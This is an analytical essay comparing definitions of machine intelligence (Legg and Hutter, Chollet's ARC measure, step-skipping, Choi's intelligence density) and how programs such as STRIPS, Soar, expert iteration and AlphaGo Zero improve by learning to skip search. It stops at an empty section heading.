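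Legg and Hutter object that mentioning limited resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody discovered a far more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The second argument is convincing, but the first is incomplete, because limited systems can still differ in how well they cope with their limits. A program whose answers get slightly worse when it has half the time copes better than one that has no answer until it has finished, and universal intelligence doesn't measure this difference. The slow reasoner also ranks low under another proposal, that intelligence consists in reaching right answers without working through the steps.

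### Learning a new skill from little

Chollet, who has also argued against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, starts by observing that developers can give a program skill either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. In his example, a program stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each, and looks up the most similar one when a new situation arises. With enough data, this program could master any video game, although it hardly generalises. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

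Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averages and the value placed on each task, the formula for one task is

$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Each term on the right except skill is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the part of that program that the system has before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant information it then receives that is new to it. If a slow learner has to see the same lesson several times, each time counts as experience because the system has not yet learned it.

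Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that cannot be derived from the system's starting knowledge combined with the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Suppose the training examples label the number −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". A very simple rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the next number is −0.1 and the right label is "true", this rule fails, while a longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. Chollet concludes that the simplest program that fits past examples can do badly on new ones, which conflicts with Legg and Hutter's trust in Occam's razor.

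For example, suppose the shortest program that plays the new game well is 100 bits long. The new player already has 20 of those bits from other games and takes in another 30 during the evening. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and she reaches a skill of 1, her score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A friend who starts with the same knowledge but needs 80 bits of experience to reach the same skill scores 0.5. An engine built for this game contains all 100 bits from the start. It has nothing left to generalise, so its difficulty and score are both 0, even if it beats both players.

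For Chollet, then, the engine's skill comes from its programmers' intelligence. The slow reasoner again does well, because the formula includes information but not time. Chollet lists computing time, energy and risk as factors that others might add.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that quick learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of quick learning. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a system that already had every skill needed to design its successor could start the loop without learning anything quickly, and Chollet's formula would give it a low score.

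### The ARC tests

Chollet built a test on these ideas, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to draw the result from scratch. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have from birth or soon after, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private to stop developers from preparing for them. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle, but in 2019 Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that could make real progress on the test.

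Chollet and colleagues introduced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, in a May 2025 paper that reported a score of 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 model. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, which makes it very close to the case of the new player. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

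These results show that language models can now work out kinds of unfamiliar rules that they could not a year or two earlier. They are much weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, because an ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, which belongs in the numerator of his formula. Calculating the denominator would require knowing how much of what Astra needed was already in its training. The percentage alone does not show whether OpenAI trained Astra on many similar puzzles and games, in which case Chollet's definition would attribute part of the score to that training rather than to intelligence, or whether the model generalised a long way.

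The 30-point difference between the two set-ups raises the related problem of deciding what counts as part of the system, since only the software around the model changed. Any knowledge about the games that engineers put into that software would count as priors, so it would raise the score while lowering the whole system's intelligence under Chollet's formula.

The tests could also fail to measure what Chollet hoped. He suggested in 2019 that a machine as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative, and recalled that researchers in the 1970s had expected chess to require the whole of human thought. To find out, researchers would have to look beyond ARC scores and check whether the models that do best on ARC also learn other new things from fewer examples.

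### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Each of these definitions produces a number, or at least lets us call one system more intelligent than another. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think this is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they point out that a graph of an intelligence explosion needs something on its vertical axis, and they deny that anything suitable exists.

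They accept that general intelligence is the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But possible goals and environments vary enormously, and there is no natural way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. One plausible model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model could give a very different result.

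The way scores are averaged can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 100 at programming and 1 at understanding people, while another scores 40 at both. An ordinary average puts the specialist ahead, 50.5 to 40. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root penalizes a serious weakness more heavily, and puts the all-rounder ahead, 40 to 10. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares AI models under a range of such averages.

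Using humans as the standard doesn't help much, because humans are specialists too. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest route. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human abilities "familiar intelligence" and those of AI "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman feats with errors that hardly any person would make. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which kept failing at a task about chess endgames although it had already loaded chess software that could have checked its positions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing large conclusions from such failures. Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition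 program mislabel a picture, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities.

The best reply is that one can often compare two systems without a scale. A third system that scored 110 at programming and 60 at understanding people would beat the other two under any sensible average, because it is better at everything. Good's ultraintelligent machine would likewise be better than any human at everything. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, similarly define artificial superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks of human interest. They use universal intelligence as a theoretical guide, and accept that the abilities of real systems may be uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that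 a machine without serious gaps is unlikely to appear, but their argument about scales doesn't establish this forecast.

The reply works for the idea of superintelligence, but not for the idea that intelligence grows at a particular rate. A ranking gives the order of a series of machines but not the distances between them. If successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, their intelligence seems to be exploding. Taking the logarithm of each score gives 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress, even though the order is the same. To say that growth is exponential, or faster, one needs a quantity with a natural unit. AI research has some, such as the time a system takes to find a way of halving the compute needed for a given result. A forecaster can make definite claims about how fast that time is shrinking without first defining intelligence.

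## Is intelligence the ability to skip reasoning steps?

Another definition of intelligence is based on the difference between working out an answer and simply seeing it. In the strongest version of this view, if two systems give the same correct answers to the same problems, the one that needs fewer explicit steps is more intelligent. An explicit step is anything the system has to carry out while solving the problem, such as trying a move, writing a line of a proof or adding two digits.

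Defining intelligence as the ability to skip reasoning steps fits how people judge one another. A student who sees the answer to a geometry problem at once seems brighter than one who needs three pages to reach it. The definition also ranks the slow reasoner near the bottom, as most people would want.

Two recent papers come close to stating this outright. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure the intelligence of living things as the efficiency of their search for a goal:

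$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\text{expected cost of blind search}}{\text{expected cost of the organism's search}}$$

An animal that reaches its goal with a thousandth of the effort that wandering at random would take has a K of 3. One paper applies the formula to amoebas following a chemical trail and flatworms regrowing a head. Even on assumptions meant to understate the result, its estimates range from two hundred to a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) times better than chance. The other paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the reasoning behind the test made of unexplained games. It defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of moves a player needs to solve a new game, so blindly trying many options lowers the score.

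### Avoiding search

Chis-Ciure and Levin built on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) described a problem as a test that a solution must pass, together with a way of generating candidates. The number of candidates usually grows exponentially, so a system with limited time can't try them all. For such a system, they wrote, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

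Suppose a game offers 30 moves at each of 4 levels. A player who examines every sequence of moves must consider 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 of them. A player who examines only the 3 most promising moves at each level must consider 81. Computer scientists describe this saving with the effective branching factor, the average number of options a search follows from each point. Here it falls from 30 to 3. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) uses the same measure to compare methods of fitting puzzle pieces into a cube.

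Newell and Simon saw a similar contrast in real chess. Some programs of their time examined a million branches, while the strongest grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure the amount of intelligence. In their view, a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a great deal of search.

The guide has to choose moves at 40 positions (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), so it saves work only if each choice takes less work than examining about 20,000 lines. It can also discard the best move. If it keeps the best move 95 percent of the time, independently at each level, the best line survives all four levels 81 percent of the time. A player who uses the saved effort to look further ahead can go 12 levels deep with fewer than 810,000 lines, but the best line then survives only 54 percent of the time. The number of lines also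 still grows exponentially at 3 moves per level, and Newell and Simon say that being selective usually postpones this explosion rather than preventing it.

Newell and Simon did not propose skipping steps as a one-line definition of intelligence. In their Turing Award lecture, they denied that there was a single "intelligence principle" and said that we measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves its ends in the face of variation and difficulty. They also thought brute-force search an unpromising route to good chess, though they knew of no theoretical reason why it couldn't work. Deep Blue later used an enormous amount of search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Someone who judges intelligence by how few steps a player needs would have to say that Kasparov was the more intelligent of two roughly equal players. I think most people would agree, which is a point in the view's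 favour.

### Habit, recognition and what seems obvious

In *An Introduction to Mathematics*, Whitehead (1911) made the related argument that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations "which we can perform without thinking about them". He thought it a serious mistake to teach people to think about what they are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and should come only at decisive moments.

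Good notation reduces the amount of deliberate thought a task requires. The equation x + y = y + x is easy to read, but stating it without symbols takes a long sentence about a first number and a second number. Whitehead said that good notation in effect increases the mental power of the human race. That is different from making each person more intelligent. A ten-year-old may be able to multiply faster with modern numerals than a Roman scholar could with Roman ones, but only because someone else invented better numerals.

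Chess experts build their own shortcuts through years of practice. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players, from novice to master, a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. In related experiments they described the same year, novices could put back about eight pieces, a third of those on the board, and good amateurs about half. Masters did nearly as well as grandmasters. But when the pieces were placed randomly, players at every level recalled only three or four on average.

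The masters therefore did better because they had learned to recognise familiar groups of pieces, which psychologists call chunks, and not because they had better memories in general. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. A later meta-analysis by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, reported in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, found that experts had a small but reliable advantage on random boards too, apparently because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

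Recognition would explain how strong players manage in very fast games, which leave little time for looking ahead. Simon came to regard expert intuition as nothing more than recognition. Researchers still disagree about how much of chess skill it explains. Some psychologists who compared grandmasters' errors under different conditions argue that search and visualisation matter more than Chase and Simon allowed.

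Yudkowsky had a version of the step-skipping view before he turned to optimisation. In a December 1996 mailing-list message, he defined smartness by what a mind sees as obvious, what it sees as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He compared the gap between "obvious" and "obvious in retrospect" to the gap between finding a solution and checking one.

He then used the definition to imagine how a mind could improve itself, a scenario he admitted he had thought of in about thirty seconds. In what he called a Perceptual Transcend, a mind automates its complicated ideas until they work like its simple ones. Anything it once needed effort to invent becomes obvious, and it can take in all of human knowledge the way we take in a picture. It can then combine these new simple ideas into more complicated ones.

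A reader objected that smartness may be a cluster of separate skills. Yudkowsky replied that his account allowed for this, since one person may be good at rotating mental images and another at tracing causes. But then different things will be obvious to different minds, so obviousness alone can't rank those minds by intelligence. His later essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he arrived at the idea of optimisation instead. One of his examples was natural selection, which gets results by trial and error rather than by seeing what is obvious.

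### Four ways to skip a step

These writers describe several different things. Suppose you ask four people for 25 × 48, and each answers 1,200 after two seconds. Anna notices that 25 is a quarter of 100, so she takes a quarter of 48 and adds two zeros. Ben memorized the answer last year. Chloe multiplies very quickly in her head. David has a feeling that it is about 1,200. You then ask them for 25 × 52.

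| Person | What happened to the steps | Answer to 25 × 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | A good choice of method made them unnecessary | 1,300, just as quickly |
| Ben | He did them earlier and stored the result | None, unless he learned this one too |
| Chloe | She did them silently | 1,300, after another calculation |
| David | He replaced them with a guess | Something near 1,300 |

All four reached the first answer without visible working, but only Anna found a method that needs less working. Ben used amortisation, which means doing slow computation once and storing what was learned. David was lucky, which a single question can't show. Chloe did every step out of sight, so she would look more intelligent than she is to anyone who counts only visible steps. The score in *ARC-AGI-3* also misses hidden computation. The paper lists time and compute among the resources that an intelligent system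 should save, but it scores only the number of moves, so a program can calculate for as long as it likes between moves.

The difference between Anna and Ben is less sharp than it looks in the table. Anna's trick also depends on a fact she once learned, that four 25s make 100. Her fact helps with many related problems, while Ben's answers only one. A chess master's chunks are somewhere in between, because they are stored but help the master pick out which moves are worth examining.

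### How much a better concept can save

Newell and Simon used a puzzle to show how much work a good choice of approach can avoid. A chequerboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles that each cover two neighbouring squares will cover it exactly. The puzzle is whether 31 tiles can cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Trying every arrangement would take what they called heavenly patience, but it is enough to notice that the two missing corners have the same colour. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

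In mathematical logic, such savings can be measured exactly, because a proof has a definite length. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that some theorems have vastly shorter proofs in a stronger system of logic. For infinitely many theorems that both systems can prove, the shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than 10^n, where n is the length of the shortest proof in the stronger one. The same is true if 10^n is replaced with any other function of n that a computer could calculate.

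In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short argument for the similar case of adding a new axiom. Take a consistent system T that includes arithmetic, and a statement A that T can't prove. With A as an axiom, "A or S" follows almost immediately for any sentence S. Suppose there were a computable limit on how much longer the proof in T could be, whenever T has one. A computer could then determine whether T proves "A or S" by checking every possible proof up to that limit. That would also settle whether S follows from T together with the denial of A. But no computer can settle this for every S, so there is no such limit.

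The philosopher George Boolos found a case simple enough to follow, in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It uses a function with three rules:

$$f(n,1) = 2 \qquad f(1,x+1) = f(1,x)+2 \qquad f(n+1,x+1) = f(n,\,f(n+1,x))$$

The function f(n, x) doubles x when n is 1 and gives 2 to the power of x when n is 2. When n is 3, it gives a tower of x twos, each an exponent of the one below. Suppose the number 1 has some property, and whenever a number has it, the next number has it too. Then f(5, 5) has the property.

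Most people can see this quickly. First-order logic allows statements about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. Its shortest proof needs at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos, so no computer could ever write it down. Second-order logic also allows statements about all properties, which makes a proof of about a page possible. That proof considers the numbers that have every property that 1 has and that n + 1 has whenever n does, and shows that the function never leads outside this group.

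This is the best evidence for the step-skipping view that I know of. Nobody has guessed anything or hidden any work, and a reader can check each remaining step. But we can't tell from a proof's length how long it took to find. Newell and Simon raised this doubt about their own puzzle, suggesting that the search may only have moved from possible ways to cover the board to possible ways to look at it. A program that prints Boolos's page also takes as few steps as Boolos did, but it didn't come up with the idea behind the proof.

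A stronger logic also requires more trust, because if it contained a contradiction, it would have short proofs of false statements too.

### A machine that skips everything

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that gives sensible replies in any conversation up to some fixed length. Its programmers have chosen a reply for every possible conversation in advance, so the machine only has to look up the exchange so far and print the stored reply. If taking fewer reasoning steps makes something more intelligent, this machine is more intelligent than any person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own.

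Block's lookup table would be too large to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) calculates that a table for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10<sup>400</sup> entries and take up about 10<sup>403</sup> bits, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The table's size is a weak defence of the step-skipping view, because Block's objection concerns what we mean by intelligence and would still apply in a bigger universe. Smaller lookup tables already exist. Chess programs use them to play perfectly in endgames with seven or fewer pieces, and nobody thinks the tables understand chess.

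A better defence is to count storage and learning as well as the steps taken to answer. Suppose one program works out every answer in 100 steps. Another takes 10,000 steps to prepare a table and then needs only 1 step per answer. After 10 questions the first has used 1,000 steps and the second 10,010. The second program's total becomes the lower one at the 102nd question. Block's machine would never reach that point, because its programmers have to prepare 10<sup>400</sup> replies and no one could hold more than a tiny fraction of those conversations.

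In *Computation, Condensation, and the Incompleteness Between Them*, Li (2026) argues that minds store information because computation takes time. A computer with unlimited time could solve the same problem again whenever it came up, but a mortal creature has to turn solved problems into quick answers. Li borrows the word "advice" from complexity theory for information that a machine can consult without having to compute it, and stresses that the work was done in an earlier phase, such as evolution or training.

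Advice can also supply answers that no amount of computation could reach. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but a table listing the correct answer for each program would give the result in one step. Such a table would be extremely useful, but having it would not make a machine good at reasoning about programs.

If we count preparation, the ranking of the two programs in the 100-step example depends on how many questions people ask, even though neither program has changed. That is reasonable for a measure of efficiency but odd for a measure of intelligence. We must also decide how much earlier preparation to count. Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula includes the resources an organism uses in its search, but not those used in evolving the organism. Chollet's definition counts learning against a system, but not time.

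### Where the steps are still needed

Stored answers don't help with a problem unlike any the system has met. Choosing steps well may help, but only if the problem has some pattern to exploit. Newell and Simon pointed out that if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no system can be more intelligent than another at finding them. A genius guessing the code to a four-digit lock needs about 5,000 attempts on average, the same as anyone else. Most real problems fall between this case and the chequerboard. When a system's knowledge runs out, it has to go back to searching, so someone learning a new board game is right to take more steps than someone who has played it for years.

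Some steps are experiments, which nobody can do in their head. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that would lead anywhere, the chance of a productive choice is

$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

When one hypothesis in ten is productive, a perfect chooser (β = 1) succeeds ten times as often as a random one (β = 0). When half are productive, the perfect chooser succeeds only twice as often. In this model, intelligence reduces the number of wasted tests but not the time each test takes.

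Skipping steps can also produce errors that feel like insight. In a well-known puzzle by Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately and confidently say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents. The step-skipping view compares only systems that give the same correct answers, so it doesn't reward this mistake. But it also doesn't reward the ability to notice when a quick answer needs checking, which would have prevented the mistake. If one person pauses over the bat and ball and answers the next ten questions instantly, while a careless person never pauses but happens to get the same questions right, the careless person ranks higher on this view for taking fewer steps, even though the first person used extra steps only where they were useful.

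Skipped steps matter less to other people when the answer is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97 with one multiplication, however the factors were found. There is no such quick test for whether a bridge design is safe, so an engineer will want to see the calculations.

An expert who can't say how they reached a conclusion may still be able to give reasons for it. Choi argues that such reasons are usually what we want when we ask "why?", since people don't report what their neurons did either. That seems right for ordinary conversation. Reasons given afterwards can support a conclusion and help others test it, but they may not describe how the expert reached it, so they are poor evidence about whether the same method will work next time.

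### Knowing a subject and answering quickly

Choi's paper, from April 2026, gives a definition that separates knowledge from speed. It measures the intelligence density of a system as

$$I = \frac{\log N}{C}$$

Here N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, meaning outputs that can't be predicted from one another. C is the length of the system's full description, including program and data. A system knows a subject if C stays fixed while N grows without limit as the problems get bigger. It has only memorised the subject if C has to grow along with the number of answers.

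By Choi's count, memorising a table of products up to 100 × 100 takes about 70,000 bits. Knowing how to multiply by the method children learn at school, with a small multiplication table and rules for carrying, takes about 800 bits and lets you multiply numbers of any length.

Choi accepts that speed looks like intelligence. A person who took several minutes to work out 3 × 4 would not seem intelligent, even if they were correctly adding 3 four times. People avoid this by memorizing small products. But stored answers increase C while adding little or nothing to N, so they lower the density. By this measure, a system that memorizes more shortcuts becomes slightly less intelligent, whereas it would be considered more intelligent if intelligence were measured by counting steps.

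Choi proposes testing whether a system knows multiplication by asking it for products too large for it to have stored. Someone who has only memorized the multiplication table will fail at 743 × 862, while someone who knows how to multiply will work it out with pencil and paper.

The definition is too broad to replace the step-skipping view. It leaves out time, so the slow reasoner counts as knowing every subject it can handle. It also leaves out correctness, which Choi treats as a separate matter, so a system that produces endless different wrong answers can still count as a powerful generaliser. However, it does identify the property that Ben and Block's machine lack.

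It also implies a limit on how many steps any system can skip. Choi argues that a program of fixed length without a loop can't know a subject in this sense. Such a program carries out each instruction at most once, so it can read only a limited number of digits and can't handle longer numbers. To handle numbers of every length, a finite system has to repeat some steps, and the number of repetitions grows with the size of the problem. Anna can multiply 25 × 48 quickly with her shortcut, but she would need weeks to multiply two numbers of a thousand digits each.

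## Can a system improve itself by learning to skip steps?

The selective player in the earlier example examined 81 lines of play instead of 810,000 because it could tell which three moves were worth examining. A program can learn that judgement from its own searches. It finds good moves by searching slowly, trains itself to pick such moves without searching, and then uses its better judgement to guide the next search. This is recursive because each improvement helps produce the next.

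In the ideal case, learning to skip steps greatly reduces the amount of search needed. Suppose a program searches 4 levels deep with 3 moves at each level, then learns to predict the result of such a search without running it. Its next 4-level search is then equivalent to looking 8 levels ahead. If it learns to predict those results too, a third 4-level search is equivalent to looking 12 levels ahead. An ordinary search to that depth would examine 531,441 lines, but this program never examines more than 81 from any one position. However, it must first search a great many practice positions, and no real program learns perfectly.

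### Stored plans and the cost of looking them up

Early AI programs stored their shortcuts as explicit plans and rules. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how a planning program called STRIPS could reuse its solutions. In a hypothetical example, a robot has to close a window and turn off a light. It pushes a box to the window, climbs up, closes the window and goes to the light. STRIPS then replaces the specific window, box and light with blanks, so the plan works for any window and any light. If the robot later has to close a different window and lock a door, STRIPS reuses the window part of the plan as a single action. A plan made of a few large steps needs less search than one made of many small ones, so this saves planning time and makes longer plans feasible.

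Soar, a program that Allen Newell helped to design, applies the same idea to every decision it makes. As Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell explain in *Chunking in Soar* (1985), it chooses what to do by consulting rules. When the rules don't settle the choice, Soar makes resolving it a new goal and searches for an answer. It then stores a rule, called a chunk, that links the relevant features of the situation to the result. In similar situations, Soar applies the rule immediately and skips the search.

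Newell and Rosenbloom had already used chunks to explain how people speed up with practice. The time a task takes falls as a power of the number of attempts. If someone needs half as long on the tenth attempt as on the first, the next two halvings come at the hundredth and thousandth attempts. So a system can keep learning shortcuts forever while gaining less and less from each attempt.

Laird and colleagues also describe a "wandering-bottleneck problem", in which the parts of a system that can't learn come to take up most of its time. If a task consists of 90 minutes of search and 10 minutes of other work, removing all the search makes it ten times faster, and learning more about search can't speed it up further. They hoped that chunking, a single fixed mechanism, could improve every part of Soar. Later versions also have reinforcement learning and more kinds of memory, according to *Introduction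 to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

Shortcuts can also make a program slower. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that a stored rule is useful only if it saves more work than it takes to keep checking whether the rule applies. This became known as the utility problem. For one rule, the average gain per problem is

$$\text{utility} = (\text{how often it applies} \times \text{work saved each time}) - \text{cost of checking}$$

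Suppose a program needs 1,000 steps of search per problem. Each stored rule saves 900 steps when it applies, but checking it takes 5 steps on every problem. The program learns 10 common rules that each apply to 5 percent of problems, then 200 rare ones that each apply to 0.1 percent. No two rules apply to the same problem.

| Rules stored | Steps spent checking | Average steps of search | Total |
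|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 common | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| 10 common, 200 rare | 1,050 | 370 | 1,420 |

With all 210 rules, the program searches less than ever but takes longer than it did before it learned any of them. Each rare rule saves 0.9 steps on average but adds 5.

Minton's program, PRODIGY, estimated how much work each rule added and saved as it ran, and threw out rules that added more than they saved. Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's book on the program reports that it typically kept about a fifth of its rules and solved problems two to three times as fast as before. That is a respectable gain, but Zito-Wolf had expected more, because rules that remove options at every choice should save exponentially more work as problems get bigger. The results didn't clearly show this. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* reports that this sort of learning brings no speed-up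 in some kinds of problem. *COMPOSER* notes that a rule's value also depends on the planner that uses it. A rule that avoids a long search does little for a program that already has another way to avoid it.

A neural network avoids this form of the utility problem. A forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, goes through a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same time however much the network has learned. But the network has to fit everything it learns into the same limited set of weights, and its answers are approximate.

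### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used a neural network to build the full loop for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They called the method expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow search, and the "apprentice" is a network that learns to imitate it. Each round has four steps:

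1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a large set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position for a good move, and the apprentice's judgement steers the search.
3. Training adjusts a new apprentice to choose the moves that the expert found.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one as the expert's guide.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds a strong move in one position but the result doesn't carry over to other positions, while a network can generalise to positions it wasn't trained on.

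Before starting the loop, Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate an unguided search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against it. Using the network to guide the search halved the search's speed, but the guided search won 97 percent of its games against the unguided one. Doubling the number of simulations without a network gave a win rate of only 56 percent. So in this case, the network's guidance improved play far more than using the same time for extra simulations.

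The apprentice's gain in a round depends on how much better the expert is than the current apprentice and how closely the new apprentice can match the expert. The loop stalls if the search finds nothing better than the network's own choices, or if the network can't learn what the search finds.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for Go. Anthony and colleagues estimate that DeepMind used about 100,000 times as much computation for training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The program began with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

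For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, asks the network to evaluate that position, and uses the answer to update the average value of the moves that led there. At every point it follows the move with the highest value of

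$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P, but shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The search therefore switches to other moves if a move with a high P leads to bad positions.

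Suppose the network gives move A 70 percent and move B 30 percent, but the search tries A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The search's verdict is then 25 percent for A and 75 percent for B, and training pushes the network towards those figures. It also pushes the network's forecast towards the actual result of the game. The quantity that training reduces is

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

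where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the forecast, π and p are the search's and the network's probabilities for each move a, and the last term, with a small constant λ, keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

After 40 days and 29 million games, the researchers compared the full program with its network alone, which played the move it rated most probable. They used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

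| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network, using a single forward pass per move and no search, came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, a program from two years earlier that searched with the help of 176 graphics processors. But search still added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero. If the Elo scale holds over such a large gap, the version with search would be favored by more than 100,000 to 1. Some of the gap comes from the tournament's thinking time of 5 seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 in training.

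The network had particular trouble with ladders, sequences of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn them early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Ladders are hard to judge at a glance, perhaps because they are easy to follow one move at a time.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's skill a network can learn. They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, evaluate 15.3 billion moves from 10 million human games at a twentieth of a second each, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations.

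The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical blunders more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of players may not be comparable. The network also had help from Stockfish, which chose among the network's five best moves when all of them seemed at least 99 percent certain to win and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

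In the researchers' own tournament, every program played on one scale:

| Program | Best rating without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | – | 2,711 |

The network solved 95.4 percent of a set of puzzles, though only 1.33 percent of the starting positions were in its training data, so it had learned far more than a list of answers. It still finished 412 points below its teacher. In tests with a smaller version, adding layers stopped helping at around 16, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a bigger network would close the gap.

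"Without search" also slightly overstates the case, because the network evaluates every legal move separately and so needs about 30 forward passes to choose one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network plays at grandmaster level with a single pass. The paper's match is weak evidence for that, since the network won 5–0 against an opponent rated a little over 2,100. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows another Leela network recognising a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Judgement can then replace what might be a very long search.

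The strongest chess engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, though on a different scale from the Lichess figures.

### Beyond games

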